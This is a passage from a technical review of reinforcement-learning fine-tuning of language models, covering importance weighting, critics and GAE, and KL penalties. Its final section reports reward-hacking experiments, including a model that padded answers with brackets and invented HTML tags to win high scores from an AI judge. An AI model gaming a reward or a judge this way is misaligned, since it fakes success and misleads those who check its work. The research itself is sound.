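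Importance weights also have a limit, which can be measured by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. It falls below half the actual number of samples when the average squared weight exceeds 2. On Qwen3-1.7B this happened at step 11, the same step at which the run with importance weights began to depart from on-policy training. The study's own method, the discrepancy-lag correction, centres the numerical part, clips the lag against the model weights that generated the data, and updates the generation program whenever the effective sample size falls below half. Its accuracy on the smaller model was 31.7%, no better than truncated weights with centring. On the larger model, updating the generation program prevented collapses that occurred with the clip alone.

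Truncation handles extreme weights by replacing any weight above a cap with the cap, so the token still counts, while masking drops the token or the whole response. Some such limit is necessary, because Yu and colleagues calculate that exact weights would raise their bound on gradient noise to more than twenty times its uncorrected value on a trained mixture-of-experts model.

A fixed cap also mostly affects unlikely tokens, because the same disagreement in log-odds changes their weights much more than those of likely tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. With no KL penalty in the objective, this cap gave the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. Raising very small weights reduced accuracy.

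Other methods limit a divergence instead of a ratio. KPop, which Yu and colleagues describe, treats each token as a choice between that token and any other, and masks it when the KL between the two programs' probabilities is too large. If the programs give a token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, the KL is about 0.14 nats. If they give it 0.001 and 0.0015, the KL is about 1,500 times smaller. A limit on KL can therefore mask the first token and keep the second, even though the ratio is 1.5 in both cases.

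Trust-region masking drops a whole response when the mismatch accumulated over its tokens passes a threshold. The VeXact study uses this method, following earlier work by Li and co-authors. Rejecting responses based on the gap between the two programs at the old weights worked better than rejecting them based on how far the policy had moved since. Combining this with token weights capped at 2 brought the GRPO run close to the VeXact control. Using K1 or K3 for the score made little difference.

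The threshold needs care because the study's formula sums K3 over all tokens and sets the limit at 0.001. A single disagreement of 0.05 in log-probability would exceed that limit, so the code may use an average instead. Masking also discards responses that might have been informative. Matching the programs avoids this, but VeXact's fixed order of arithmetic is slower, and neither VeXact nor FP16 removes staleness. Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested truncated weights for the numerical gap while running both programs in FP16. The weights improved M2PO only slightly and did not solve the problem of data 256 updates old.

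### What the reference penalty adds

REINFORCE stayed stable without a clip or a KL penalty when the programs matched and the data was fresh. M2PO trained on data 256 updates old and stayed stable for thousands of updates without a reference penalty. In these settings, controlling the distance from the behaviour policy was enough to prevent collapse.

The evidence that a reference penalty can do the same job is limited to moderate staleness, as in the runs of Shah and colleagues. Zheng, Zhao and Chen report that adding a KL loss improved stability in early experiments at higher staleness, but that they still needed a separate limit on updates to prevent collapse. They describe the loss as the KL between the old and new policies, although the DeepSeek-R1 formula they refer to measures KL from the reference. Their experience is a reason not to rely on the penalty alone, but they give no figures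 to show how much it helps.

A reference penalty restricts the lag only indirectly. Two checkpoints that are each 0.01 nats per token from the reference can be about 0.04 nats per token from each other if they have moved in opposite directions. That is twice the average that M2PO allows. A stronger penalty would bring the checkpoints closer together but would also limit how much the model could learn.

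The KL penalty acts less directly on numerical mismatch than on stale data. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the penalty is zero, yet the generation and training programs already compute different probabilities for the same tokens. The penalty could still help by slowing the policy changes that amplify this error. Neither the VeXact comparison nor the Countdown experiments tested this, because all their updates omit the penalty. A direct test would vary both β and the limit on distance from the behaviour policy in the same set of runs, once with matched software and once with mismatched software.

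## Experiments with learned value estimates

Almost all the runs in the previous section trained without a critic, so bad value estimates can't explain why they collapsed. A critic adds another source of error, which can ruin training even when the reward is accurate and the data are fresh.

### An early test on stored conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, combined previously collected data, learned value estimates and a KL penalty. They trained chatbots built from recurrent networks on 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The new chatbots had no conversations with people until training was over. The reward came from simple measures of the conversation, such as whether the person replied cheerfully, wrote a lot or laughed, plus a bonus for asking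 questions.

The method was Q-learning, in which a network estimates an action value Q(s, a) for every possible next token a, meaning the expected reward if the model picks that token and then continues as well as it can. The training target for each estimate is the immediate reward plus the largest estimate at the next position, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary used here were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would be about 0.4 too high on average, and the target would carry that error back to the previous token's estimate. Trying the overrated token would soon correct the error, but a model trained only on stored data cannot do this.

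A KL penalty towards the reference policy discourages the model from choosing tokens that are rare in the data. In one version, it also replaces the maximum with a soft average, β log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β). With the same errors and a uniform reference policy, this average is only 0.05 too high at β = 0.1, but the overestimate returns to 0.4 as β falls towards zero.

Ninety people chatted with the trained bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The total scores have error margins of about 1.5 to 1.8.

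| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| Best-valued token among samples from the reference | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| Soft version with a KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |

Without the penalty, the policies moved quickly and continuously away from the reference. The plain Q-learning bot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit, often with nonsense. Making the estimates pessimistic, by taking the lowest of several predictions from randomly thinned copies of the network, didn't fix this. Sampling candidate tokens from the reference policy and choosing the one with the highest value didn't fix it either. Jaques and colleagues explain that the value network had drifted,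 so its estimates for ordinary language had become unrealistic. They had also left out one part of the original sampling method, which may have worsened its results.

The KL penalty mainly kept the bots from getting worse. The penalised bots drew more positive reactions than the reference model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Without the penalty, training failed because the learned value estimates were too high and the policy learned only from stored conversations, so no new ones could correct the estimates. The policy could also easily exploit the bonus for asking questions.

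### How PPO's critic learns, and what λ does

PPO's critic estimates V(s_t), the reward to expect given the text so far, rather than a value for each possible next token. Developers usually build it from a language model or a reward model, replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number. They then train it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and a target. The simplest target is the reward that the response eventually earned. With a verifier, this target is 1 at every position in a correct response and 0 at every position in a wrong one, so the best prediction is the probability that a continuation succeeds. The same text rarely appears twice in training, so the critic has to infer this probability from similar texts.

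Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into advantages. It starts from the surprise at each token,

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is any reward that arrives at that token, and V is zero after the response ends. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and the later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction after that token, plus any immediate reward. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and if the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). Intermediate values of λ give the final reward less weight the further it is from the token.

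| Tokens until the reward | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^−21 % | 0.004% | 100% |

Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at every position and the response earns a reward of 1. At λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of 0.7. At λ = 0.95, the last token still gets 0.7, but a token 100 positions earlier gets 0.004. A perfect critic would make this fading harmless, because its prediction would rise right after a good step, and that rise would give the step its credit. A λ below 1 relies on the critic for this. Setting λ = 1 removes most of that reliance but makes the advantages noisier, because each one depends on the randomness in all the tokens the model samples afterwards.

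The same formula usually also sets the critic's targets, which are V(s_t) + A_t. At λ = 0.95, the target for a position 100 tokens from the end consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions. The critic's errors near the start of a long response can then persist for many updates. At λ = 1, the target is the actual reward.

λ can also change how much the KL penalty matters when the penalty is part of the reward. If the policy gives a token 1.65 times the probability that the reference does, the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.005, and it arrives immediately. In the example with the constant critic and λ = 0.95, that is more than the 0.004 of reward that reaches a token 100 positions from the end. The same β would be almost negligible at λ = 1.

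### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace a training failure entirely to the critic. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at ByteDance to solve competition mathematics problems by writing long chains of reasoning. A verifier gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set the KL coefficient to zero, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule-based reward the way it can exploit a general reward model. They followed common practice for the critic, initialising it from a reward model and using λ = 0.95.

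Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were larger for earlier tokens.

They attribute this to initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished text a lower score. Used as a critic, it predicts low values early in a response and higher ones later, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each of these rises increases the advantage that GAE assigns to the preceding tokens.

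A bonus shared by all possible tokens at a position would cancel out on average, so the position bias alone doesn't fully explain the shorter responses. An example suggests how the bias could still contribute to them. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 whether the model stops halfway or continues, but the critic's prediction rises evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 over 1,000 tokens. Halfway through, the prediction is 0. Stopping there gives an average advantage of 0.5. Continuing spreads the same 0.5 over 500 tokens, and at λ = 0.95 only about 0.02 of it is credited to the decision to continue. Training would therefore reinforce stopping, although both choices are equally good. At λ = 1, both would have an advantage of 0.5.

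The second problem they identify is the fading reward, which leaves a badly initialised critic with little to correct it at early positions. Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two repairs:

1. Before reinforcement learning, freeze the policy, generate responses and train the critic on their actual rewards (λ = 1). This is value pretraining.
2. During reinforcement learning, keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets but use a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. This is decoupled GAE.

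The table gives accuracy on the AIME competition with a context of about 8,000 tokens. In the VC-PPO rows, the critic's λ is always 1.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The comparison between PPO and VC-PPO at λ = 0.95 is the most informative, because only the critic's training differs. With value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. Accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning also varied with the amount of pretraining, from 20.6% with 50 steps to 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the drop at 150 steps may reflect overfitting. With a context of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME compared with 38.9% for GRPO, but their scores on graduate-level science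 questions were almost the same (48.8% for VC-PPO and 49.4% for GRPO).

Their derivation that plugging in any value function adds no bias to the policy's gradient holds only for the prediction used as the baseline, V(s_t). When λ is below 1, the advantage also contains predictions about later text, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient, as in the collapse they observed.

### From VC-PPO to VAPO

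*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and changes the policy's λ again. With λ fixed at 0.95, the policy's advantages on long responses still depend almost entirely on the critic. VAPO therefore sets λ from the length l of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant. The reward's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α) for any long response. If α were 1, λ would be 0.99 for 100 tokens and 0.9999 for 10,000, and in both cases about 37% of the reward would reach the start.

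The method also makes several changes that don't involve the critic. It raises PPO's upper clipping limit, weights all tokens in a batch equally, samples several responses per prompt, and trains the model to imitate correct responses. The paper includes the usual KL-penalised objective, but the clipped loss as written has no separate KL term.

Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 updates. Plain PPO reached about 5%, and DAPO, an earlier method without a critic, scored more than ten points below VAPO. No VAPO run crashed, which shows that training with a critic can be stable on long responses. The score doesn't measure the critic's contribution, however, because several of VAPO's other changes could also have improved stability.

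VAPO did less well in a later comparison. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its version of VAPO averaged 32.0% on mathematics, below PPO's 34.6%. The two were level with the 8-billion-parameter model (37.6% and 37.5%). Its PPO used λ = 1 throughout, which avoided the fading reward that had severely weakened the earlier baseline. Yuan and colleagues had found λ = 1 clearly worse than 0.95 for the policy, so the best setting evidently depends on the model, the response length and the quality of the critic.

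### Checking a critic against sampled continuations

A language model can restart from any point in a response, so researchers can measure a critic's accuracy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2025) stopped responses after each reasoning step, sampled 256 continuations from the current policy and used the share that reached the right answer as the true value. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on two sets of mathematics problems, with an exact verifier and λ = 1.

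The experiments used the K3 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss, with β = 0.0001, the lowest of four values tried. At this β, a drift of 10 nats incurs a penalty of about 0.001 of reward, so the penalty could have done little to restrain the policy. Each batch of 512 responses supplied 16 updates, so the data were slightly stale.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, and much less often early in training. It sometimes gave high values to texts that almost never led to a correct answer. Its errors grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the opening steps resemble the training data and the critic can partly memorise them, while later steps vary more.

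Another test checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20% expected by chance.

Explained variance, the usual diagnostic, would not have revealed this, because a critic can score well on it just by separating easy problems from hard ones. It measures the share of the variation in values that a critic's predictions capture, and these critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests a healthy critic. Suppose half the texts come from a problem that the model solves 80% of the time and half from one that it solves 20% of the time, and values within each problem have a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic that predicts 0.8 for every text from the first problem and 0.2 for every text from the second explains 90% of the variance without using any information about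 individual steps.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, it generates nine continuations, averages their rewards to estimate the value, and gives every token in the step an advantage equal to the change in that estimate. A single estimate is unbiased but can have a standard error of up to 0.17. The estimates were still 70% to 90% accurate by the same 0.05 criterion, partly because success or failure is nearly certain at many positions and all the continuations agree.

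VinePPO outperformed PPO and critic-free methods such as GRPO on both models and both data sets. Its extra generation made each update slower, but it needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy on the harder problems.

| Model | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates to match PPO | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
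| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

PPO and VinePPO use different advantage formulas as well as different value estimates, though Kazemnejad and colleagues describe value estimation as the only difference. PPO at λ = 1 subtracts the critic's prediction from the response's own reward, so on fresh data a bad critic adds noise but doesn't bias the average update. VinePPO uses the change in estimated value from one step to the next, regardless of how that response ended. Its gains could come partly from this less noisy formula, which needs more accurate value estimates than a near-random critic can provide.

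Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, gave the clearest evidence on stability. At a temperature of 1.0, PPO diverged, while VinePPO learned faster than at lower temperatures. Both methods reused their data equally, so stale data alone can't explain why PPO diverged, though it may have contributed.

### Missing changes within a response

Training the critic on actual rewards stops the fading but doesn't ensure that the critic's prediction falls when a response makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, with λ = 1, a verifier and each batch split into only two parts. They chose nine points along each response, sampled 128 continuations from each point, and checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured success rate. Agreement was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no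 better than guessing. One response correctly derived sin²x = 0 but then gave x = 0 as the only solution. The measured success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Because the data is nearly fresh and the errors do not fade, they must come mainly from how the critic learns. Every position in a response has the same target, either 0 or 1, and the loss does not directly train the critic to predict the difference between one position and the next. Averaging over rounds would not remove errors that persist through training.

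TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) builds the critic around those differences. If the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule says that each new token changes the log-odds of success by

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

If the chance of success is 50% and the model writes a token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the chance rises to 75%. A second such token raises it to 90%. TPPO's critic produces one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. Training uses only the final outcomes, so the individual numbers may not match the true ratios.

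With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. The improvement is real but very small. During full training, the new critic beat PPO's critic by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints.

The gains in the policy's performance were larger. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model. TPPO also had smaller gradients than PPO, and its entropy fell more slowly.

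Wang and colleagues link these gains to better advantage estimates, whose signs agreed with those of the sampled estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. But this agreement is a weak test of the critic. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies strictly between them, the sign of the advantage, which is the reward minus the prediction, depends only on the reward. The signs can disagree only when a prediction falls outside that range, which TPPO's formula rules out, or when the sampled advantage is exactly zero because all 128 continuations end the same way as the original response. The second case appears to have been more common in the PPO-trained model's responses.

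The new critic's loss function also affects stability. Wang and colleagues normally train the critic with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting probabilities. When they used squared error instead, performance deteriorated early and stayed well below that of ordinary PPO. One likely reason is that small outputs add up. An average of 0.001 per token over 8,000 tokens totals 8, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 99.97%. If that prediction is wrong, cross-entropy produces a large corrective gradient, while the gradient from squared error is more than a thousand times smaller.

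### Training without a critic

GRPO and similar methods avoid all these problems because they have no value network to initialise and no λ to choose. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, omitting the value network saves 112 GB of memory, including the optimiser's, for a model of seven billion parameters. These methods also perform about as well as those with an ordinary critic. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GRPO averaged 35.4% and 38.5% on mathematics with the two models, about one point above PPO in each case.

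The group average is a sensible baseline for the start of a response, but it does not adjust for what the model writes after that. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and one response makes an early mistake that reduces its chance to 2%. An accurate critic would give the tokens after the mistake an advantage of −0.02 in nearly every case, while a baseline of 0.5 would give them −0.5, before any normalisation. The average squared advantage of these tokens is about 0.02 with the critic and 0.25 with the group average, so they add far more noise to the gradient when the group average is used. On stale data they also add to the drift described in the previous section.

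Critic-free methods assign credit poorly because they give every step in a response the same advantage, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success.

These methods also need several responses to every prompt. With eight responses and a success rate of 2%, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. A critic can learn from one response per prompt. With one response, TPPO averaged 44.9% on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, only a point less than with eight responses.

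### Can the KL penalty make up for a bad critic?

None of these experiments varied β and the critic's accuracy together. The study of collapse by Yuan and colleagues and the study of missed changes by Wang and colleagues both set β to zero. The 2019 dialogue experiment compared training with and without the penalty but didn't measure how accurate the value estimates were.

A typical KL penalty would probably not have prevented the shrinking responses. The KL is zero at the start of training, when the critic is most misleading. In the example of stopping halfway, the critic's estimates favour stopping by 0.48. Even if the policy stopped almost every time at a point where the reference stops once in a million times, the penalty at β = 0.01 would be only 0.14.

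There is better evidence that a poor critic leads the policy to use some of the divergence the penalty allows on changes that don't help. At the same KL divergence from the reference, VinePPO was consistently more accurate than PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that many steps have an advantage of zero under VinePPO, so it leaves them alone, while PPO changes them unnecessarily. A stronger penalty would limit both these changes and the useful ones.

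Their choices of β suggest a similar relationship. When they tuned GRPO and a related critic-free method for stability, they chose 0.003, thirty times the value they used for PPO and VinePPO. Noisier advantage estimates may need a stronger KL penalty, but they don't report how each method performed at other values of β. They also ran VinePPO with one, three and nine continuations per step. Accuracy improved as the value estimates became more precise, but all three versions used the same β, so the results don't show whether more precise estimates need a weaker penalty.

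## Experiments on reward hacking under a KL penalty

Most of the experiments so far used verifiers, which rarely mark a wrong answer as right. Learned reward models and AI judges are easier to exploit, and detecting exploitation requires a second measure of quality that training does not optimise.

Measuring true reward throughout training lets researchers distinguish three possible effects of a KL penalty. The penalty may prevent hacking, so that true reward rises and stays high. It may only delay hacking, so that true reward peaks later but still falls. Or it may slow all learning, including useful learning, and so offer no benefit over stopping an unpenalised run early.

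### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

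The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats.

In both cases true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

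- reinforcement learning: true reward = d (a − b log d)
- best-of-n: true reward = d (a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but β here is the penalty coefficient.) The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats, where n is 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers don't expect it to hold very close to the starting policy.

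For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where its derivative, a − b log d − b, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b times d. The table uses the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, with reward measured in standard deviations.

| KL in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
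| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The proxy reward in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to d over the whole range, so the training score did not show where the peak was.

The location of the peak is very sensitive to b. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.48 to 1.86. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. A KL limit that suits one proxy can therefore be far too tight or too loose for another. Policy size mattered less, since a six-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

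True reward would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been only independent, normally distributed noise, so its fall also rules out that explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, for which the proxy's score no longer tracks quality.

### What the penalty did beyond stopping early

All the runs described above had β set to zero. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Penalised runs followed the same curve of true reward against KL as unpenalised ones but stopped sooner, an effect the researchers call "akin to early stopping". At a given KL, penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward but showed no measurable gain in true reward.

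In the worked example, a penalty that makes the run settle at 55 nats prevents the decline. A weaker penalty that lets the run drift to 200 nats only delays the decline, and a stronger one that holds it at 10 nats loses 0.3 of the available reward. Stopping an unpenalised run at 55 nats works as well as the best penalty. On this account, the penalty's one advantage is that nobody has to stop the run at the right moment, but somebody still has to choose the right β.

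Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs also kept PPO's clipping, which indirectly slows drift from the starting policy. They don't know why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The experiment used a large reward model in place of people, so the results don't cover errors that this model shares with its proxies, or responses that merely look good to a human labeler.

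### How much optimisation the data can support

More preference data raised the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K nats, guided by M comparisons, can then gain at most

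σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, gives the familiar growth with the square root of KL. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further movement away from the reference has nothing to draw on. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats.

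To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In place of a trained policy, they either selected the best of up to 8,192 responses or reweighted those responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the optimal policy π*. The highest true reward grew in line with the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99.

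The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, log M fits almost as well as its square root (0.990 against 0.992). Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the larger data sets also covered more prompts, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The theory explains why gains stop but not why true reward falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers true reward on average. This equality is not guaranteed for trained reward models.

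### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two variants that use other loss functions, and tested each at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the data set.

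With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as β decreased and the model moved further from the reference. Runs with the loosest constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. At the same β, IPO kept the KL lower than the other two losses did, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

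The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows than that the formula should include a logarithm.

β matters here, since a large enough value kept the model in the range where win rate still rises with KL. The usual training statistics gave little help in choosing β because, for a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked preferred responses was strongly related to the win rate. Penalising length, which DPO is known to exploit, changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation.

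### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

A KL penalty restrains every departure from the reference policy, including good ones. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the squared norm of the policy gradient. They reason that hacked rewards often lie on sharp peaks in the reward surface. If adding a stray bracket to a wrong answer sharply raises a judge's score, the score is changing much faster than quality could. A policy on a flat part of the surface should encounter fewer such jumps.

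Computing the gradient of a gradient's size is expensive, so they approximate it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of responses.
2. Shift the weights a small distance ε along g, which makes the model slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses, and call it g′.
4. Restore the weights and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength.

Where the reward surface is nearly flat, g and g′ barely differ, so the extra term is close to zero. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update was g′ apart from clipping.

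The supporting proof shows that if the true reward changes smoothly, sharp jumps in the proxy reward imply errors in the proxy. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

The first comparison used learned reward models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels for the reward model and later judged the trained policies. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

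| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These results are evidence that a well-chosen KL penalty can sometimes do more than stop training early, contrary to the claim that this is its only effect. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate in training, including the unpenalised runs, and the penalty still added between 4 and 9 points. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since they took the best of two to five values of β and an unpenalised run has no β to choose. They also put the penalty in the loss rather than the reward.

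Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but its lead depended on the reward model. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with two more reward models. With the most accurate of the three, reference resets reached 42.4%, gradient regularisation 40.2% and the plain KL penalty 38.5%.

### Fooling a judge that knows the answer

The clearest case of hacking came from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models twice, once with a rule that checks the final answer and once with an AI judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judge received the problem, the correct solution, and the model's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

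| Method | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model lost nearly all its initial ability. When the smaller model was trained, also without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early and then declined. The smaller model had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores even though it had the correct solution. The gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began.

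With the larger model and the judge, the KL penalty prevented the collapse, and accuracy ended 18 points above the starting level. With the smaller model and the judge, it kept the judge's marks at plausible levels, but improved accuracy over no penalty by only about as much as results varied between random seeds. With the smaller model and the rule, where there was little to exploit, it lowered accuracy by 8 points and appears only to have slowed learning.

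The size of gradient regularisation's advantage over KL is less certain. In these runs the researchers did not tune β, which they set to 0.05, or γ. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for the unregularised runs, and chose the higher one for gradient regularisation. A tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

They also describe a milder problem under rule-based rewards. Unregularised models concentrated on the formatting reward at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of an unregularised 1.5-billion-parameter model on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. The researchers also call this reward hacking, although the reward was accurate and the model was neglecting hard questions more than exploiting a flaw. They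 did not test a KL penalty on MATH.

Gradient regularisation could encourage hacking if the proxy has a maximum that is flat but wrong. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer that ends with a confident summary. Small changes to such an answer would not change its score, so gradient regularisation might steer the policy towards this flat region. The gradient norm would then be a misleading indicator of hacking. Under GRPO this could happen with any exploit that works every time, because a group of identical scores produces no reward gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the danger of flat, incorrect maxima but did not observe it in their experiments.

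### Reference resets and ensembles

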